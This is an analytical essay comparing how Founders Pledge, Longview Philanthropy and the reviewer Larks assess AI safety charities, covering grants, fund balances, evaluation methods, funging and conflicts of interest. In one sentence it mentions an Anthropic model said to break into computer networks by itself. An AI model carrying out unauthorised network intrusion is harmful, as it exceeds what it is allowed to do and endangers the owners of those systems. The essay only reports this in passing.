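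The EvalEval Coalition, which has about 400 members, works to make AI test results easier to compare. Two groups can run the same test on the same model and get different scores because they set it up differently, and they may not record how. The coalition wrote a common format for recording results, which the American government's testing centre adopted. The $63,000 grant pays for a website where officials and researchers can compare results. It is the smallest of the five grants and perhaps the easiest to justify, since every test is more useful if others can interpret its results.

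The other two grants paid for political work and coordination. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience is using polls and press coverage to defend Britain's AI safety institutions, which Founders Pledge thinks have lost political support. Future Matters, a Berlin nonprofit, runs groups through which about 130 organisations share information and plan their responses to events. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos, a model that could break into computer networks by itself, dozens of organisations each worked out a response alone, and some of their public messages contradicted each other. Better coordination would save effort, though it could also lead many organisations to make the same mistake.

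The fund still supports dialogue, and in October 2026 it granted $100,000 for talks on AI and nuclear weapons, with working groups in Geneva and exercises meant to inform United Nations discussions. Founders Pledge lists two further grants that month, totaling $150,000, for work on how conflict in space could lead to nuclear war.

### The money still in the fund

Donors gave the Global Catastrophic Risks Fund $8.25 million in 2025, about three quarters of all the money it had received since its launch. The fund spent about a fifth of that amount during the year and held $7.46 million on 3 December 2025. Founders Pledge said that much of the money had arrived late in the year and that it would spend "the vast majority" in the coming quarters. It also wanted to be able to respond quickly to crises.

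Both reasons are sensible, but the announced grants fall far short of that plan. The fund contributed about $960,000 to the five early grants, excluding members' separate gifts. The October grants bring the total to about $1.2 million, a sixth of the fund's balance the previous December. This is a minimum, since the fund may have made other grants in 2026, but it would have had to give several times as much to spend most of the money.

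A fund's large balance matters to donors deciding whether to give now. If the managers already have more money than they can grant well, a new donation may sit unspent when a charity could use it at once. Founders Pledge presents its Global Catastrophic Risks Fund as the one that acts now, and has a separate Patient Philanthropy Fund for donors who want their money invested for the long term.

### How Longview chose its grants

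Longview launched the Emerging Challenges Fund in August 2022 as the Longtermism Fund. Longview's staff chose grants on AI, biological threats and nuclear weapons.

Longview Philanthropy's *Grantmaking* describes a two-stage investigation. Staff first draw up a long list of projects with the help of outside experts. For the most promising ones, they ask what the biggest effects would be, what would happen without the grant, how capable the key people are and how the project might fail or do harm. In the second stage, they try to settle the remaining questions, agree a final budget and predict what the grant will achieve. Longview recommends a project if at least two team members consider it exceptional. The project doesn't need everyone's support, which suits hits-based giving.

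Longview gives the donors it advises a written report that includes the best case against a grant and numerical predictions of its results. After the payment, staff check in regularly with the recipient. They assess whether the grant did better or worse than expected and whether they would make it again, and they investigate again before renewing it. The predictions are especially valuable in a field with so few measured outcomes, because staff have to state what they expect before they know how a project turned out.

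For this fund, Longview also preferred projects with a legible theory of change, meaning that a wide range of donors could understand the public explanation of how the project would help. It favored recipients that would benefit from having many different donors, though staff acknowledged in Longview Philanthropy (2025), *Join 2000+ people donating through the ECF*, that this was not true of every recipient.

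The first test made sense for a public fund, but it probably excluded some good projects. Technical research can be hard to explain, and groups trying to influence a government may not want to publish their plans. Longview could recommend those projects to its private clients.

### The AI grants of the Emerging Challenges Fund

The early AI grants mostly supported technical work. Giving What We Can, which then wrote the fund's reports, explained two of them in August 2023. Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas at Harvard received $110,000, mainly for computers and graduate students, to study how AI models work internally. Longview based that decision on excellent reviews of their earlier research. ARC Evals, which later became METR, received $220,000 to test whether new models could cause catastrophic harm. It had already tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before their release.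 It needed millions of dollars over the next 18 months, so the grant covered only a small part of its costs.

In 2024 Longview gave $733,000, more than half of the fund's grants that year, to six European civil society groups. The EU had invited them to help draft the AI Act's Code of Practice, which describes how developers of general-purpose models can meet their legal duties. Companies could easily afford to send lawyers and engineers to the discussions, but the groups needed money quickly. Longview considered the grants an ideal use of the fund because the groups also had to show that they did not depend on any single interest.

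The case for these grants is strong because a small change to binding rules can affect every company that sells its models in Europe, and the opportunity to shape the text would not last. Support from many small donors made the groups less dependent on one rich backer. But Longview chose the groups for those donors, so the grants still depended on one organisation's judgement.

There is also a risk of funging, where other funders give less to an organisation because it has received a grant. According to Giving What We Can's *Emerging Challenges Fund*, major funders will often respond to the fund's grants in this way. Giving What We Can regards this as good because those funders can spend the savings on other projects to protect the future. A donor who shares their priorities may not mind, but one who gave because of a particular charity may in practice have paid for something else.

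Longview made six grants from the fund in 2025, after raising $1.5 million from 2,171 donors. The policy grants supported US–China discussions of AI and arms control, and ways to bring skilled people into government. The research grants supported tests of AI systems, studies of whether AI could help people misuse biology, and work on how rapid progress might affect society.

### Why Longview closed the fund

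In 2026, Longview Philanthropy announced the closure of its Emerging Challenges Fund, which had received contributions from more than 2,000 donors and granted over $3.5 million. Running a public fund across several causes took a lot of time, and Longview thought it was better at advising major donors. The fund's size supports that explanation, since the $1.5 million it raised in 2025 was about 3 per cent of what Longview directed that year, and one wealthy client could have given as much.

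The final round of grants was to include donations already in progress that arrived by 30 September. Longview promised a final grant report later in the year, but it does not seem to have published one by early December.

Longview suggested Giving What We Can's Risks and Resilience Fund to small donors, though it had not studied the fund in depth. Townsend (2023) wrote in *Evaluation report* that Giving What We Can planned to pass half of that fund's budget to Longview's own Emerging Challenges Fund. Donors who follow Longview's suggestion have reason to check where that half goes now.

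### The private Frontier AI Fund

Longview's larger AI fund remains open to people who can give more than $100,000. Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund* reports that the fund raised $20 million and paid out $11.1 million between December 2024 and September 2025. The grants went to 18 organisations, averaging about $617,000 each, for research, engineering, training, communications and advocacy. The fund granted about three times as much in those nine months as the public fund did in four years.

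Longview offers the fund's first grant report only to people considering a gift of that size. It says privacy lets it support riskier, more ambitious or confidential projects. Publicity could damage a sensitive negotiation or a political campaign, so Longview has a good reason to keep some grants secret. Its case for withholding the whole report is weaker, because many research groups would lose nothing if the public knew who funded them.

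In the comments on Longview's 2025 post, Zach Stein-Perlman endorsed the Frontier AI Fund because he expected it to choose charities that would do a lot of good with additional money. He was much less enthusiastic about another private fund for work on digital sentience, the possibility that AI systems could have experiences that matter morally. He feared it would draw people to questions about present-day AI, such as whether today's systems are conscious, and neglect decisions that could affect vast numbers of digital minds in the distant future.

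Zach Freitas-Groff, who manages the digital sentience fund, replied that the long-term future was his goal too. He estimated that about half of the money from the fund and the donors he advised went to building the field and 40 per cent to research, while most of the rest paid for work with AI companies. He argued that the field first needed more researchers, engineers and lawyers, and that a fund manager could not control exactly which questions they would pursue. Stein-Perlman still doubted that people who entered the field for other reasons would later turn to the questions he cared about.

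## How advisers' methods differ from individual reviewers'

Donors who didn't want to rely on an adviser could use the reviews of AI safety organisations that Larks, a pseudonymous writer on the EA Forum, published every year from 2016 to 2021. Larks had a background in institutional investment and likened the job to a stock analyst's. He read the papers each organisation had produced that year, judged their quality, and compared them with what the organisation had spent. He then divided its cash and promised grants by its budget for the coming year to estimate how long it could survive without new donations, and so how urgently it needed them.

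### Papers against plans

Founders Pledge and Longview consider a charity's record, but they also give a lot of weight to its people and plans. Larks distrusted that approach. He thought many funders around San Francisco just looked for brilliant individuals, and he worried that they overfunded good talkers and people they knew socially. Founders Pledge's recommendation of CSET, which rested above all on the think tank's founding director, is the kind of decision he had in mind. But his own method could not have assessed CSET when it opened, because a new think tank has no papers to read. Larks accepted this limitation, and thought people who knew the founders should fund new organisations until they had a record the wider public could judge. The public would then take over the funding, much as private investors back a start-up before it reaches the stock market.

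Because Larks relied on papers, he also left out most political work. He could not tell who deserved credit for the growing interest in AI safety, so he mostly ignored outreach. He also believed that progress depended on persuading AI researchers, and that pressing governments for rules before those researchers agreed might do more harm than good. Most of the charities Founders Pledge recommended in 2024 try to influence governments or funders, so its recommendations rest on a different theory of how AI becomes safe.

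Larks worked mainly from public sources, so readers could check his verdicts against the papers, but he missed whatever researchers discussed only in private documents. Organisations also sent him their finances, and in 2018 one gave him confidential information that he said might have affected his conclusion. The advisers rely much more on confidential information, such as Founders Pledge's private ratings.

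Advisers and individual reviewers differ most in how they handle unfavourable verdicts. Larks had donated for years to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, one of the oldest AI safety groups. In late 2018 the institute announced that it would keep most of its results secret by default. Larks agreed that secrecy might be necessary, but he stopped giving, pointing out that a group with nothing worth publishing would behave the same way. He also wrote that the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge was too unfocused to merit a donation for AI work. He printed his final choices in a simple letter code so that readers could make up their own minds first.

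Founders Pledge publishes the charities it recommends, but a donor cannot tell whether staff investigated and rejected an unlisted charity or never looked at it. Even Larks, an individual reviewer, was not fully candid. He thought much AI safety research was poor, but he disliked conflict and mostly followed the field's habit of ignoring weak work instead of criticising it.

In 2018 Larks disclosed a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a job application to another group he was reviewing, and friends at about a dozen organisations. By 2021 he had so many conflicts of interest, some confidential, that he told readers to assume he might have one with every organisation he covered. That warning was honest, but it gave readers no way to correct for any particular bias. Founders Pledge states that it has no reciprocal relationship with any charity.

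Because the reviews came out every year, readers could also see when Larks's opinion changed. In 2018 he praised the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute for producing so much on a small budget, and donated to it. The institute then received $250,000 from another donor and hired a second full-time researcher, but it published less in 2019 than before. Larks wrote that this might be bad timing, donated again, and said he would want to see more the following year. Longview also checks whether its grants met expectations, but mostly in private.

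### CHAI, judged twice

Larks first reviewed CHAI in detail in December 2018, about a month before Founders Pledge's report on existential risk appeared. Both assessments were favourable. Founders Pledge followed Open Philanthropy's judgement, and also credited CHAI with having three papers accepted by a leading machine learning conference. Larks commented on ten pieces of CHAI's work that year and six the next.

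Larks called two of the 2019 papers excellent. One was about how a machine might learn what people want while learning how they make mistakes. The other was about preventing AI agents from doing irreversible damage by making them consider how their actions would affect a range of randomly generated goals. Larks admitted that he did not really understand why either method worked as well as it did, and said he had generally not checked the proofs in the papers he reviewed. He was judging as a well-informed outsider, and a specialist might have disagreed.

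His figures on CHAI's finances were probably more useful to a donor:

| | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 (planned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHAI's spending | $1.45 million | $2 million | $2.15 million |

At the end of 2019 CHAI had about $4.65 million in cash and pledges, enough for 2.2 years. A gift of $100,000 would have extended that by about two and a half weeks. Larks's 2018 review had put CHAI's 2019 budget at around $3 million, so CHAI spent about a third less than planned, which suggests that its work was not limited by money.

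Larks noted CHAI's large reserves and that a considerable part of its work concerned nearer-term problems. He still donated because he saw few other chances to fund technical safety research. A donor who cared more about urgency could have used the same figures to choose another charity. Founders Pledge's profile contains no budget, so donors cannot use it this way. Neither assessment shows what an extra donation would achieve. Dividing output by spending gives an average, and a charity with a good average may have no use for more money.

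The two verdicts still support each other better than those of Founders Pledge and Open Philanthropy do, because Larks reached his by reading the papers. Founders Pledge left CHAI out of its 2024 recommendations, and earlier donors cannot tell from the new list alone whether CHAI had become less effective, needed less money or lost out to stronger candidates.

### Why Larks stopped

In 2022 Larks announced that there would be no seventh review. The work took too much time, he had too many conflicts of interest, and he no longer needed the project to stay involved in the field. He also doubted that it could still help small donors. Open Philanthropy and FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose owners gave heavily to AI safety, were by then funding the field generously. Larks thought this left a small donor with three options:

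- support a large organisation that the big funders already back, in which case they will give less to make up for it
- support a large organisation that they have rejected, in which case the donor is probably wrong
- support a small organisation they have never heard of, which a reviewer is unlikely to know about either

The effect of funging can be written as a formula. Suppose a donor gives an amount g to a charity. A large funder responds by cutting its own grant by a fraction f of that gift and spends the savings on its next-best project. If a dollar does v units of good at the charity and m units at the next-best project, the gift achieves

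g × [(1 − f) × v + f × m]

When f is close to 1, v has almost no effect. The gift still does good, but mostly through the funder's next-best project, so it hardly matters which of the funder's charities the donor picked. That is why Larks concluded that a donor could support any of them. His argument supports giving up reviews of charities much more than it supports giving up donations.

It also depends on f being high, which Larks had earlier given a reason to doubt. In 2018 and 2019 he complained that Open Philanthropy sometimes limited its funding to 50 or 60 per cent of a charity's needs. Some charities said this amounted to matching other donors' gifts. If each outside dollar brings in another from Open Philanthropy, f is −1 and the charity gains twice what the donor gave. The big funders were also less dependable than they looked. When FTX collapsed in November 2022, charities that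 had counted on its money needed other donors.

The advisers answer that they look for gaps the large funders leave, but their record is mixed. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience and FAR AI, two of Founders Pledge's 2024 choices, have both received millions from larger funders. However, a large funder may turn down a good project for reasons unrelated to its quality. *Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund* (Townsend, 2023) describes a project that another funder referred to Longview, which was better placed to fund it, for reasons that remain confidential.

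The advisers' reply is most convincing for small and new organisations. Longview has provided the first money for some projects and helped to create at least one organisation, and Founders Pledge designs projects itself. A reviewer who waits for published papers can't do that. Larks in effect conceded this in 2019, when he decided to give some money to the Long-Term Future Fund, which pools donations and makes many small grants, because it could reach projects he could not. Donors who follow his reasoning rely on fund managers' judgement for the grants that outsiders find hardest to check.

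One reader replied to Larks that the reviews could now do the most good by changing big funders' minds. Larks later said he had never known how many people the reviews helped. Some donors told him, occasionally years afterwards, that they had found them useful, and he eventually learned that Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, had mentioned one. Austin Chen of the funding platform Manifund offered to pay for reviews of 2022 and 2023.

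### Between rules of thumb and GiveWell

Chen made that offer in a forum discussion about why nobody did for long-term risks what GiveWell does for global health. One participant suggested that Founders Pledge came close. Another disagreed, saying that it relied mainly on rules of thumb, such as the organisers' track record and general reasoning about their plans.

Tom Barnes of Founders Pledge called this "mostly correct", but said that staff did not rely on subjective judgement alone. He said their methods fell somewhere between heuristics and GiveWell-style cost-effectiveness modelling, depending on what was feasible for each cause. A colleague added that much of the work was at an early stage and not yet quantified. It had concentrated on areas such as climate and nuclear risk, where people agree more often about whether a project helps or harms.

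Barnes's description is far more modest than Founders Pledge's general claim that its research can make a gift a hundred times as effective, and it is the better guide for AI. Larks's method was no more scientific, and he said so. He compared papers with budgets by instinct, but he showed readers both.

Other participants doubted that anyone could copy GiveWell in this field. The charities GiveWell recommends do much the same thing for years and can nearly always use more money, whereas an assessment of an AI safety group may soon be out of date. One participant thought people in the field were too friendly with each other for candid evaluation.

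### Who evaluates the advisers

Giving What We Can tried to provide some of that scrutiny in November 2023, when it evaluated Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund. Six of the 16 fundraising organisations it had asked named Longview as an evaluator they might rely on if a review was favourable. Townsend and a colleague spent about ten working days on each organisation they evaluated, including planning and discussion. They saw nearly the full reasoning for several of the fund's grants and a summary for the rest, along with papers on six other Longview grants or investigations.

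The evaluators were impressed by how many experts Longview knew and how closely it questioned them. For one technical grant, Longview's staff consulted two independent specialists and the previous funder, and made part of the money conditional on the first year's results. The evaluators looked for gaps in the argument for the grant and found none, but said they lacked the expertise to judge its main premises and had to trust Longview and its advisers. They could better test Longview's judgment on an older grant, because it had predicted what the charity would achieve. Using public information, they found that the charity had done at least as well as predicted.

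Longview had not systematically checked those forecasts itself. Forecasts were optional, and staff checked them only when considering whether to renew a grant. This weakens one of the main attractions of Longview's method, since forecasters who rarely check their forecasts learn little from their mistakes. Townsend also found that some investigations were much less thorough than others, and at least one barely discussed how much money to give. Longview had no standard measure of benefit and no fixed threshold for funding. It persuaded the evaluators that ranking the available projects was enough while it made so few grants.

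The fund's public reports were also one-sided. Longview's staff nearly always discussed a grant's possible harms, or the case against it, in their internal documents, but the public reports left this out. Townsend mostly blamed Giving What We Can, which had written those reports, and urged Longview to be more even-handed. A forum reader later asked whether the fund could publish more of its reasoning without much extra work, given how much Longview had already written down.

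Giving What We Can recommended Longview's fund because its process was sound, its grants seemed plausibly very cost-effective, it suited a wide range of donors, and the evaluators knew of no clearly better alternative. The last reason is weak, because they had compared it with only one other fund, the Long-Term Future Fund. They thought Longview had the better process but could not say which fund would do more good with an extra dollar, so they planned to split the money equally between the two. They had not yet examined Founders Pledge's Global Catastrophic Risks Fund but hoped to do so in 2024.

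The evaluation had a serious conflict of interest, which Townsend disclosed at the start. Giving What We Can had proposed the fund in 2022 and chosen Longview to run it, and it handled the fund's publicity until partway through the evaluation. Two of the three outside commenters on the draft, Tom Barnes and Matt Lerner, worked for Founders Pledge. They knew the subject well, but Founders Pledge's own fund was next in line for evaluation.

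### Who pays for the advice

Open Philanthropy has paid for much of the advice that donors receive free. It lists ten grants to Longview totaling about $22.3 million. The largest, nearly $16 million in October 2024, was for Longview's operating costs. Open Philanthropy has also given $400,000 to the Effective Institutions Project, partly for advising philanthropists on AI governance.

Founders Pledge has received about $15.3 million, including six earlier grants worth $11.3 million and the $4 million in Good Ventures' *Founders Pledge — General Support (2025)*. Founders Pledge described its grants from Open Philanthropy as "unrelated" to its 2019 recommendations. The grants did not pay for any particular verdict, but they were for general support, which can cover researchers' salaries among other things. Open Philanthropy's *Founders Pledge — General Support (2018)* describes $5.2 million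 over three years, which cover both the original report and its 2020 update.

There is no evidence that Open Philanthropy told any adviser what to recommend. The more likely danger is that advisers' staff hesitate to criticise charities their funder favours, or that the funder supports advisers who already think as it does. Open Philanthropy did criticise Founders Pledge publicly in 2018, when it said the group's expansion in Europe had fallen short of expectations.

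The advisers can reasonably reply that charging members would discourage some from seeking advice, and that taking commission from charities would be much worse. Founders Pledge (2025) says that every dollar it spent on operations in 2024 led to $26 in donations, of which $16 went to its highest-impact recommendations. Across its first decade the figures were $35 and $7, so members have been following its advice much more closely. However, these ratios include any money that members would have given without Founders Pledge.

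Shared funding and shared research also affect how much weight a donor should put on agreement among funders. Open Philanthropy, Founders Pledge and Longview have all backed the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. Suppose a good charity is three times as likely as a poor one to win a funder's support. Three independent endorsements would then multiply the odds that the charity is good by 27, but if two of the funders had just copied the third, the odds would only triple. The multiplier here is probably between 3 and 27, because Founders Pledge did its own research on the centre but belongs to the same circle of funders and experts.

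Advisers have good reasons to work together. When several funders like the same charity, each may hold back, hoping another will pay, and Townsend found that Longview designed at least one grant to avoid this. Some projects are also too expensive for one funder, which is why Founders Pledge joined Longview in founding a consortium to reduce nuclear dangers, according to its *GCR Fund Impact Report* (2025). This cooperation gets projects funded, but it leaves donors with fewer independent opinions.

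Money from AI companies could create a different conflict. Founders Pledge's members include people behind Replicate, a company that runs AI models for other developers. The Anthropic founders' pledges would make AI wealth far more important to every adviser. A charity that campaigns for strict limits on AI could reduce the value of donors' shares in AI companies, so an adviser might avoid recommending it even if no donor asked it to.

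Founders Pledge accused AI companies of racing ahead without enough caution in its 2024 report, which is some evidence against this worry. People who have built AI systems may also understand the dangers better than most donors, and some want to pay for outside scrutiny. Before following a recommendation, a donor can reasonably ask how much of the adviser's running costs come from people with large holdings in AI companies.
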